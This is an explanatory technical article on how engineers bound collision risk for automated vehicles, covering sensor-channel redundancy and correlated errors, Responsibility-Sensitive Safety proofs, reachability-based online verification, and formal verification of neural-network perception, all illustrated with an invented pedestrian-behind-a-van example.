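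A test team could easily bias its sample by collecting images only when the car reports an object nearby, which would leave out the objects the car missed. Vaicenavicius and colleagues rule out any sampling that depends on what the sensors detected.

They present the case as a teaching example in which false braking is harmless, nothing else on the road moves, and the car never steers. The stricter target, one collision per million kilometres (1.6 per million miles), covers only one kind of hazard. The American rate for all causes was below one reported injury per million miles in 2017, according to federal figures that Vaicenavicius and colleagues cite. They also concede that when nobody understands a system's workings well, brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a rare combination of conditions.

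### Two separate sensing channels

Mobileye treats the miss probability itself as a product of the miss probabilities of two separate sensing channels. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and the production car will combine the two systems. Each channel produces its own complete description of the surroundings, whereas the more common design merges the data from all the sensors into one description. Mobileye claims that every update to a merged system would need hundreds of millions of hours of validation data, compared with tens of thousands for a separate channel.

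Ars Technica's *Intel’s Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there’s a problem* (2018) gives the arithmetic behind the claim. If each channel makes a serious error at most once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail together about once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or roughly a billion hours. This calculation treats each hour as one trial. Treating each second as a trial would give more than three trillion hours for the same error rates, so the result depends on how long an error lasts. Counting errors per encounter with a pedestrian avoids this problem, because each channel either reports the pedestrian in time or doesn't.

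In the invented example, perception may miss 5 in 100,000 pedestrians. Two independent channels meet that allowance if each misses no more than

$$\sqrt{0.00005} \approx 0.0071,$$

or about 0.7% of encounters. About 420 failure-free encounters per channel would support that rate at 95% confidence, and about 520 per channel would support both claims at once. Testing the combined system directly takes 60,000.

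This saving assumes that the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian. False alarms then come from both channels, so a company may be tempted to require both to agree before the car brakes hard. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a compromise in the BMW Personal Pilot L3, a system that drives the car under limited conditions. The system switches to a safe fallback path when the car breaks two or more safety limits, each calculated from a different sensor channel. If the invented car had three such channels and required two of them to see the pedestrian, any two misses would be enough for a collision. Even if the channels failed independently, that would happen in 15 of 100,000 encounters, three times the allowance.

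### When both channels miss the same pedestrian

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the channels fail independently. Philip Koopman, whom the article quotes, found it hard to believe that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as Mobileye assumed, and wanted someone to demonstrate that independence in practice. Industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid added that the software joining the channels can introduce its own errors.

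Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculated how much a departure from independence costs. Let $p$ be the miss probability of each channel and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same pedestrians. The probability that both miss is

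$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

When $p$ is small, $p^2$ is tiny and the second term quickly becomes the larger one. The table applies the formula to the invented example. The correlations of 0.24 and 0.58 come from experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues.

| Correlation | Both miss, per 100,000 encounters, if each misses 0.7% | Multiple of the allowance | Failure-free encounters per channel that would meet the allowance |
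|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 420 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 2.4 | 820 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 15 | 6,000 |
| 0.24 | 173 | 35 | 14,400 |
| 0.58 | 412 | 82 | 34,800 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, when one channel misses a pedestrian, the other misses the same one about 11% of the time instead of 0.7%. The joint miss probability is then 7.5 in 10,000, fifteen times the allowance. Redundancy still reduces the testing needed at that correlation, to 6,000 encounters per channel, a tenth of what the direct test takes, but the reduction is far smaller than it would be if the channels were independent.

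The last column also assumes that the company knows the correlation. To use the figure of 420, the company would have to show that the correlation is no larger than about 0.007. By the approximation that Gottschalk and colleagues use, this takes about 54,000 encounters even if the true correlation is zero. That is almost as many as the 60,000 needed for the direct test, as one would expect from Butler and Finelli's argument.

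### Do neural networks fail independently?

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or to sort tiny photographs into ten categories. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, architecture and method of choosing starting values, then measured how often both misclassified the same picture.

The correlation between two networks' errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for photographs when the networks were alike in every respect, and fell only to 0.58 and 0.65 when everything was different. Almost all of the reduction came from using separate training images, and changing the architecture made hardly any difference. A company that hires a second team to design a second network, but trains both networks on the same recordings, may therefore gain little of the independence it hopes for.

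The researchers also tried to make the networks fail differently by penalising shared mistakes during training. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. Five normally trained networks were all wrong on roughly 4% of letters, whereas five independent networks with similar accuracy would all be wrong on about 2 letters in a million.

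In the experiment closest to Mobileye's design, five networks each received an image of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The correlation was about 0.24, much lower than when all the networks received the same image but still far from zero. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that, with correlations like those they measured, the test data needed would fall by at most a factor of ten.

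These are toy problems, and five views of a digit differ much less than a camera image and a radar echo. The networks' error rates were also far higher than the 0.7% in the pedestrian example, and correlations among common errors may not hold for rare ones. The study is good evidence against assuming independence, but it is of little use for estimating the correlation between Mobileye's two channels.

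An older experiment found the same problem in ordinary software. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification. Across a million inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, which suggests that people working separately can still find the same cases difficult.

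Difficult conditions alone can produce this effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each channel misses 0.1% of pedestrians in dry weather, which accounts for 90% of encounters, and 6.1% in heavy rain, which accounts for the other 10%. Each channel's average is still 0.7%. Suppose too that the channels' errors are completely independent within each kind of weather. Both channels still miss the pedestrian in 37 of 100,000 encounters, nearly all of them in the rain. That is more than seven times the allowance, even though the correlation between the channels' errors across all encounters is only about 0.05.

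This also suggests a partial remedy. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect the remaining noise in a camera and a lidar to be almost unrelated once the weather and the layout of the scene are fixed. An assessor could then measure each channel separately in rain and in dry weather, multiply the results within each condition and add up the products. But it is hard to know which conditions to separate. Gottschalk and colleagues tried sorting pictures by how uncertain the networks were about them, and the errors within each group remained correlated.

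### Mobileye's answer

Mobileye anticipated the objection in a white paper that the Ars Technica article quotes. It argued that bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog and heavy rain affect both cameras and lidar, but the camera is likely to miss a real object while the lidar reports one that isn't there. This physical argument is reasonable, and it makes a correlation as high as 0.58 seem unlikely. But in the invented example, the correlation must be below about 0.01 to get most of the promised saving. Listing how sensors differ can't establish that, and no sensor on the car can detect a pedestrian whom the van hides until the last moment.

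The company still uses the product rule. In its current description of its safety method, it says that separating the sensors increases "independence", meaning that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of each channel's chance of missing it. Within each channel, it also runs different algorithms for the same task, such as finding vehicles both by appearance and by comparing views from several cameras. *True Redundancy* gives no measured rate at which both channels miss the same object.

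Mobileye's wider safety argument has changed more. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a long average time between failures is essential but not sufficient. A company must also eliminate "unreasonable risk" and state openly which risks it considers unreasonable. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, developed the idea at a trade show in January 2025. According to Driving Vision News' summary, *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025), he separated errors that engineers can easily reproduce on a test track, such as failing to notice a baby lying on the road, from rare failures that nobody can predict or reproduce. Mobileye uses the process in ISO 21448 for the reproducible errors and redundancy for the unpredictable failures, so that at least two subsystems must fail before the car does. Using redundancy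 for the unpredictable failures is more defensible, since an error that recurs whenever a certain object appears is also the kind most likely to affect both channels.

Other engineers try to make the channels differ in method as well as in sensors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a fallback perception path that uses no machine learning alongside the main path of neural networks. The two paths then can't share errors caused by common training data, although fog or a badly placed van could still make both fail. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* sets a stricter rule for redundancy, requiring each channel to keep its original integrity level (the grade that determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it) even when another channel can do the same job.

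The invented company can avoid assuming that the two channels fail independently by recording 60,000 encounters with all the sensors and counting how often both channels miss the pedestrian. This takes more data than testing each channel separately, but the company can still count misses in recordings instead of collisions. Mobileye collects data from driver-assistance systems over billions of miles, and this data is excellent for testing the camera channel. But most of those cars have no lidar, so the company can't use their recordings to measure how often both channels would miss the same pedestrian.

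## Proving a planner safe under stated assumptions

The pedestrian budget in the invented example starts from a proof that the car avoids every serious collision if certain assumptions hold. Such proofs usually concern the planner, because engineers can write much of its task as equations of motion. The best-known is in Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that determine when a car is too close to another road user and how it must respond.

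### The safe distance and the proper response

The simplest case is one car following another along a single lane. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the follower is still speeding up. The follower takes a moment to react and then brakes less hard than the car in front. To avoid a collision even then, it needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max,\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\min,\text{brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,\text{brake}}}\right]_+ .$$

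Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\max,\text{accel}}$ during that time, then brakes by at least $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$. The front car brakes by at most $a_{\max,\text{brake}}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

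When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". For the first $\rho$ seconds the car may still accelerate within the limit, and then it must brake at $a_{\min,\text{brake}}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof is by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. The gap must shrink to $d_{\min}$ before the cars can collide, and $d_{\min}$ is by definition large enough for the proper response to work in the worst case. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without hitting anything. If it stops, it waits until the gap is safe before setting off. The same argument then applies to every later dangerous moment.

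*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 study of the method's logic, describes a crucial feature of such rules: they reduce future safety to a condition the car can check now, without predicting the whole journey. The check also takes little computation. The car considers each road user separately, works out the limit each one puts on its acceleration, and obeys the strictest. This works only if the rules are defined so that these limits don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate and brake at once when the car ahead braked.

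### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the formulas to sideways movement, oncoming traffic and junctions, and prove that if all road users follow the rules, nobody collides. A single self-driving car among human drivers gets a weaker guarantee, that it will not cause a collision. It can still be hit, for example if it is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS requires it to dodge such a car when it can do so without causing another crash.

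On a typical residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority, and the car must allow for someone standing in view to set off in any direction. But the car may make "reasonable" assumptions about how fast hidden road users move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car may assume a child behind a parked car will not jump into its path. A car that follows this rule could hit the invented pedestrian behind the van without breaking any condition of the theorem. The invented company counts that collision as a failure, so it can use the RSS formula but needs a stricter assumption about hidden people.

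### Stopping for the pedestrian

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the car travels at 10 m/s (22 mph), takes 0.5 seconds to respond and does not accelerate in that time. The pedestrian crosses at right angles, so $v_f$ is zero. On a dry road the car can brake at 6 m/s², and it needs

$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2\times 6} = 13.3 \text{ metres}.$$

On a wet road, where it can manage only 3 m/s², it needs 21.7 metres.

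These figures set requirements for perception. On the dry road, perception must report the pedestrian before the car is within 13.3 metres of them. The half second has to cover everything from the light reaching the camera to the brakes taking hold. If perception runs at ten images a second and waits for three more images to confirm a detection, the car needs another 3 metres. If perception can overestimate the distance to the pedestrian by a metre, the car needs another metre.

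Because the van hides the person at first, the planner has to choose its speed before anyone appears, and the safe speed depends on how long a person is visible before reaching the car's path. Let $g$ be the gap between the side of the van and the car's path, $u$ the fastest walking speed the proof allows for, and $b$ the car's braking. A person who has just become visible needs at least $g/u$ seconds to reach the path. If the car is far enough away to stop, it brakes. If it is closer than that, it should keep going, so that its front has passed before the person arrives. One of the two always works if

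$$\rho + \frac{v}{2b} \le \frac{g}{u}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \le 2b\left(\frac{g}{u}-\rho\right).$$

The table gives the highest speed that meets this condition for a person walking at up to 1.5 m/s.

| Gap between van and car's path | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m/s (4 mph) | 1 m/s (2 mph) |
| 1.5 m | 6 m/s (13 mph) | 3 m/s (7 mph) |
| 2 m | 10 m/s (22 mph) | 5 m/s (11 mph) |

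If the person may run at 3 m/s, no speed is safe at a gap of 1.5 metres, because the person can reach the car's path before the car responds. The condition is somewhat too strict for the company's purpose, since a collision at walking pace is rarely serious. It is too lenient in another way, because the person could still walk into the side of the car.

### Which assumptions are reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to help set the values in their formulas. A working group of the engineering association IEEE partly addressed this in April 2022 by publishing an industry standard, IEEE 2846. For a set of driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find and validate numerical values for these assumptions. IEEE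 2846 does not cover errors in perception or prediction, and the working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

A company can look for values for its assumptions in traffic recordings. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method and expressed their assumptions as kinematic bounds (limits on quantities such as speed and acceleration). A pedestrian could still move faster than anyone in the recordings, so the invented company still needs the allowance in its budget for people who exceed the assumed speed.

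### Computing where everyone could go

RSS uses formulas that engineers derive beforehand for each type of situation. Reachability analysis instead computes every position that each road user in the current scene could occupy in the next few seconds.

A person standing 4 metres from the car's path who can run at up to 3 m/s could reach the path in 1.33 seconds, ignoring the time needed to speed up. The person's possible positions form a circle whose radius grows by 3 metres every second. If perception may misplace the person by up to half a metre, the circle starts with that radius and reaches the path after 1.17 seconds. The program computes a similar set for the car, whose position is uncertain because of sensor noise and imperfect steering. If the two sets do not overlap at any moment, no behaviour within the assumed limits can lead to a collision.

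Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the program computes larger ones that certainly contain them. It may therefore reject a safe plan, but it never accepts an unsafe one. Computing these sets is slow, and *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a survey, identifies the trade-off between a realistic vehicle model and a manageable calculation as a major limit of the method. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff handle crowded scenes by starting with crude, oversized sets and refining them while time remains. If time runs out, the car still has a valid answer, though it may be more cautious than necessary.

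Engineers can run such an analysis before release, but only for the classes of situation they think of. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that even after grouping similar situations, there would be too many to verify. Online verification avoids this by checking each plan as the car drives. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of this approach with a real automated vehicle. But Pek later wrote that existing methods were not ready for use because they were too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second, could not guarantee safety beyond a limited time horizon, and often had no alternative when a plan failed the check.

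*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) addresses these problems with a safety layer that works with any planner. When the planner proposes a trajectory, the layer predicts everything that other road users could do within the traffic rules. It also looks for a fallback manoeuvre that leads from the new trajectory to a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. If the check succeeds, the car follows the new plan. If it fails, the car still has the fallback verified in the previous cycle, so each safe step guarantees that another is available, as in RSS.

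The researchers tested the layer on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. This was a demanding test because safety depended entirely on the layer. In a 2020 press release from the Technical University of Munich, Matthias Althoff, one of the researchers, also reported no loss of driving performance.

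In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey said that the work oversold its real-world usefulness, since the tests took place entirely in simulation. Another commentator there objected that the method apparently ignored uncertainty in the car's perception. According to Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?*, the researchers replayed recorded incidents to the algorithm. This further weakens the test, because people in a recording can't react to what the car does differently.

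This guarantee also doesn't rule out every collision. Pek and colleagues call it "legal safety" because it holds only while others obey the traffic rules. It covers the invented pedestrian only if those rules, as the engineers encode them, allow someone to step out from behind a van.

### How a faulty controller can pass a proof

Engineers can also check a proof about a driving rule with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

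In *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022) used the prover KeYmaera X on a controller that must stop for obstacles in its lane. In each cycle of their model, an obstacle appears or stays where it is, an ordinary planner requests an acceleration, the safety controller accepts or overrides it, and the car moves for up to $T$ seconds. To prove that the car never hits the obstacle, the engineer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that must be true at the start, remain true after every cycle, and imply that the car is safe.

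The controller in their first example is faulty. Let $D$ be the distance to the obstacle, $a$ the planner's maximum acceleration and $b$ the available braking. The controller accepts the planner's request whenever

$$D \ge vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 .$$

This ensures that the car won't reach the obstacle in the next cycle, but not that it can still stop afterwards. In a numerical example, the car stands 1 metre from an obstacle and the cycle lasts 1 second. The planner requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s², and the controller accepts it. A second later, the car is 0.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 1.8 m/s. With braking of 3 m/s², it needs 0.54 metres to stop.

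KeYmaera X nevertheless proves this controller safe. The proof is valid, but it depends on a flawed assumption that obstacles appear only where the car can still stop. This is reasonable when an obstacle first appears, because no controller can avoid one that appears right in front of a moving car. But the model applies the assumption again in every cycle. Once the car is too close to stop, the assumption rules out the obstacle staying where it is, so the proof covers only the cases in which it has moved out of the way.

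The remedy is to require the loop invariant to leave room for an obstacle that doesn't move. The proof of the faulty controller then fails. A correct controller leaves room to stop after the next cycle as well:

$$D \ge vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

With a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², that comes to 1.67 metres in the example, so the controller would have prevented the car from starting.

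In another of their examples, the engineers assume so much about the ordinary planner that it never makes a dangerous request. The safety controller then never has to intervene, so the proof succeeds whatever the controller contains. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest checking for this mistake by deleting the controller from the model and trying the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it doesn't show that the controller works.

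The invented company could easily make the first mistake by assuming that nobody steps out within the car's stopping distance. At 10 m/s this excludes everyone who appears within 13.3 metres, and at 20 m/s everyone within 43.3 metres. The proof therefore covers fewer pedestrians as the planner drives faster, even though the theorem remains true. An assumption about how fast people walk avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the car's speed.

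### Learned planners

A planner made of neural networks is a long calculation with learned numbers, and it contains no driving rule for a prover to examine. Engineers can still try to bound its output. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once engineers know which units have positive inputs, the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. But for 300 such units, there can be as many as $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of positive and negative inputs. Verification tools therefore have to rule out most combinations without examining each one, or produce bounds that are too wide.

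Verifying the network in a closed loop with the vehicle it controls is even harder, because each command moves the car, which changes the network's next input. The tool has to carry a set of possible states through the network and the equations of motion repeatedly, and the excess in each bound carries over into the next. The 2022 survey describes methods that could do this for simple networks and simple limits on the vehicle's state, with aircraft collision-avoidance systems as a prominent application. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified networks for a drone version of one such system. Each network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft. According to the survey, it was still unclear how such networks would perform in cars.

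*Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey of model-based and AI-based methods, points out that a proof also needs a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. More computing power would not provide that statement. "Stop for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead" is precise if the input is a list of objects and distances, but if the input is a camera image, somebody would have to define which images contain such a pedestrian.

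The practical alternative is a doer/checker design with a verified checker. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) combines RSS with an older design of this sort, the simplex architecture. An advanced controller drives until the RSS condition fails. A decision module then switches to a simple baseline controller, which carries out the proper response, and switches back once the condition holds again with a margin. The proof covers only the condition, the response and the switch, so the company can retrain the advanced controller without redoing the proof.

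The same approach works with much newer planners. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions and reachability analysis checks them. The system uses other vehicles' most likely trajectories to rule out actions that would break traffic rules, and the set of all their possible movements to determine where the car must not go. It also computes a fail-safe plan in parallel, so the car has a fallback if the language model makes a bad suggestion.

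Adding a checker to an end-to-end system still leaves perception to verify. The checker needs the positions of other road users, which a network that outputs only steering commands doesn't provide. The company then has to build a separate perception system for the checker and show that it detects pedestrians reliably. If the driving network does produce a list of objects, the checker can use it, but then both the planner and the checker miss any pedestrian left off the list.

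The overrides also carry a risk. Suppose the checker in the invented car brakes hard once every 100 miles, or 100,000 times in the 10 million miles in which the company permits one serious collision. If 1 in 100,000 of these stops leads to a serious crash from behind, the overrides alone cause as many serious collisions as the company permits. The frequency of overrides depends on the learned planner, so the company has to measure it by driving, and again after retraining.

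### Ice, slopes and worn brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examine RSS in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the work and employed one of the three. They accept the physics but question how the car would obtain the values the formula needs. Braking depends on the road surface, slope, tyres and brake temperature. A car in a tight bend has less grip left for stopping. The car in front may have better tyres than the formula allows for, and the two cars may not drive over the same patch of ice.

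They computed the safe following distance for two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), with a response time of half a second. Some of their results are below, with braking in units of $g$ (9.8 m/s²).

| Braking the rear car can rely on | Hardest braking by the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 *g* or more | Up to 0.3 *g* | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1 *g* | 0.7 to 1 *g* | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 *g* | 0.7 to 1 *g* | 100.1 m |
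| 0.05 to 0.1 *g* | 1 *g* or more | 727.2 m |

The formula gives the last distance when the front car stops instantly and the rear car is on ice. Always allowing for these conditions would make a car useless on a dry summer day, but if it never allows for them, it will sometimes lack the protection the proof seems to offer.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula. It compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the rear car has the weaker brakes, as the original proof assumes. If the rear car has the stronger brakes, the cars can collide before they stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car starts braking at 4 m/s², and the rear car stays at that speed for 1 second before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car would travel 5 metres less before stopping. But two seconds after the front car starts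 braking, the rear car has gained 4 metres on it, so if it started 3 metres behind, it has already hit the front car. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

Koopman and colleagues address the larger problem by dividing the ODD into many small ones, such as flat dry road at a certain speed or a hill with patches of ice. In each, engineers can set tight limits on grip and slope and prove the planner safe within those limits. The car may still misidentify which small domain it is in. Koopman and colleagues prefer this approach to putting probability distributions into the RSS formula, because that could negate much of the benefit of a formal proof. They leave the mathematics of switching between the small domains for later work.

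Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said in 2017 that the values could differ on wet roads, ice and snow, so the two sides agree more than the criticism might suggest. But neither proposal removes the risk of choosing the wrong values. If the hypothetical car uses the values for a dry road and detects the pedestrian at 13.3 metres, but can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 7.1 m/s (16 mph). The company has to show that such mistakes are rare enough to fit within its allowance of 1 in 100,000 encounters for brakes and grip.

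Koopman and colleagues argue for adjusting caution to context, using nearly the same situation as the invented example. They suggest that a car should slow down when children are nearby, slow to a crawl when a ball rolls into the road, and expect few children in the middle of the night. Sensible people drive this way, and it would keep traffic moving. But a car that speeds up at night because children are unlikely relies on an estimate of how often people step out, so the proof no longer covers the cases where someone does.

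### From the model to the car

A proof about a model applies to the car only if the car's software and hardware behave like the model. In the invented calculation, the brakes reach full force at once. If the force builds up steadily over 0.2 seconds, the car travels about another metre. If the checker runs ten times a second, it may detect the pedestrian up to 0.1 seconds late, which adds up to another metre at 10 m/s. Engineers can include such delays in the response time only if they know about them. The program code can also differ from the proved rule because of rounding, a wrong unit or a late message. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's ModelPlex method (2014) partly addresses these mismatches by deriving checks from the proved model. The checks run while the system operates and detect when its behaviour no longer fits the model.

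Perception errors are harder to account for in a proof. A proof can allow for a limited error in a reported position, as in the example of the growing circle, but it can't allow in this way for a pedestrian whom perception doesn't report at all. Koopman and colleagues add that filtering makes false measurements less likely but can't rule them out, since several bad readings can occur in a row. Collecting enough readings to make that risk negligible may take longer than the car has to react.

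## Bounding the errors of learned perception

The proofs about the planner start from a list of road users and their positions, and the invented budget allows perception to report the pedestrian too late in at most 5 of 100,000 encounters. Engineers can't prove this limit the way they prove a stopping distance, because no formula defines which pixel patterns show a pedestrian. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that the lack of specifications causes trouble even where nobody attempts a proof, because engineers also rely on specifications to write unit tests and divide a system into modules.

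Engineers prove or test a substitute for correct perception. They can require the network's answer to stay the same when a labelled image changes slightly, or use a sample of labelled data to set error margins. They can also calculate how large an error the controller tolerates and test how often perception errors stay within that limit.

### Following bounds through a network

Neural-network verification starts from a labelled image $x^0$ and lets every pixel value change by up to $\varepsilon$. The tool then tries to prove that the network $F$ gives an acceptable output for every image in the resulting set:

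$$F(x) \in A \quad\text{for all } x \text{ with } |x_i - x^0_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i .$$

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets out the problem in this general form. An invented network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1-h_2-0.5 .$$

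It reports a pedestrian when $y$ is positive. For the recorded input (0.6, 0.4), $y$ is 0.3, so it reports one.

Suppose each input may change by 0.12. The simplest method computes a range for each unit in turn. In this case, $h_1$ is at least 0.76 and $h_2$ is at most 0.44, so $y$ is at least −0.18, which doesn't rule out a miss. The bound is too loose because it combines the lowest $h_1$ with the highest $h_2$, although $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1$ is low and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1$ is high.

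Better tools keep each bound as a linear expression in the inputs, so that such links survive. The sum $x_1+x_2$ is always positive in this range, so $h_1$ equals it exactly. The difference $z=x_1-x_2$ runs from $l=-0.04$ to $u=0.44$, and $h_2$ lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at those two ends:

$$h_2 \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y \ge 0.083\,x_1+1.917\,x_2-0.537 \ge 0.04 .$$

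The network therefore reports the pedestrian for all inputs within the limit. If this bound had also been too loose, the tool could have split the problem into cases with $z$ positive and $z$ negative and bounded each separately. In this network the split gives the exact minimum, 0.06. If the inputs may change by 0.2, no method can prove that the network always reports the pedestrian, because the input (0.6, 0.2) gives $y=-0.1$ and the network misses the pedestrian. A tool that finds such an input returns it as a counterexample.

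### What the tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the best ones still combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. In 2017, Katz's team needed between seconds and days to check each property of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The leading tools now settle many of those properties in about two seconds.

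The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on four sets of image problems.

| Task | Network | Allowed change | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller core, 52×52 pixels | Small changes to the whole image | 66 of 72 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, up to 64×64 pixels | Each pixel value by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | 0 of 45 | 36 |
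| Recognising indoor objects | Four or six layers, 32×56 pixels | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 of 100 | 6 |
| Classifying photographs | VGG16, 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 | 0 |

The result for VGG16 shows that a large network is not always hard to verify, although some of the 18 cases change only a single pixel. The object detector is the closest to a driving task, but it was shrunk to make verification easier, and a one-megapixel camera image has about 370 times as many pixels as the detector's input. The property is also modest, since it requires only that at least one box still identifies the same object. The traffic-sign networks recognised between 82% and 96% of German test signs, yet no tool proved any of the 45 cases.

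These shares don't describe ordinary images, because the people who propose such problems often remove the easy ones. Ladner and colleagues also give results for all 10,000 test images in a standard set of small photographs. One network, trained to be easy to certify, classified 83.5% of them correctly. The tool could prove that 66.0% were classified correctly and would remain so if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained for changes of 8 steps, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The first network's error rate of 16.5% on unaltered photographs is thousands of times higher than the invented company allows for pedestrians, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

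A company also has to trust the verification tool. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. On a set of small vision transformers (a newer type of image network), a tool named ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, against 123 for the winner. The proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the set would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs, though ACT's result may be real progress. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes errors in both the design and the code of earlier certification tools, and uses a formally verified tool instead. Many of the tools also prove results for exact arithmetic, whereas the car's computer rounds every number, which can matter when an output is close to the threshold.

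Object detectors add another complication because they output boxes. Engineers usually score a box by its overlap with the true one, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. *VerifIoU* (2024) applies this formula to bounds on a box's edges to find the worst possible overlap, for a detector that draws a single box round a runway. It leaves three problems for later work: handling ordinary YOLO detectors, handling the step that removes duplicate boxes, and deciding the maximum distance at which a stable detection of the runway should be expected. *COMMIT* (2024) uses limits on the predicted box's position, size and rotation to compute a similar lower bound on overlap for systems that combine several sensors.

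### Certifying by adding noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the layers at all. It takes any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that $f$ gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that the answer of $g$ stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

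$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on how often $f$ returns the leading class under noise, $p_B$ is an upper bound on how often it returns the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

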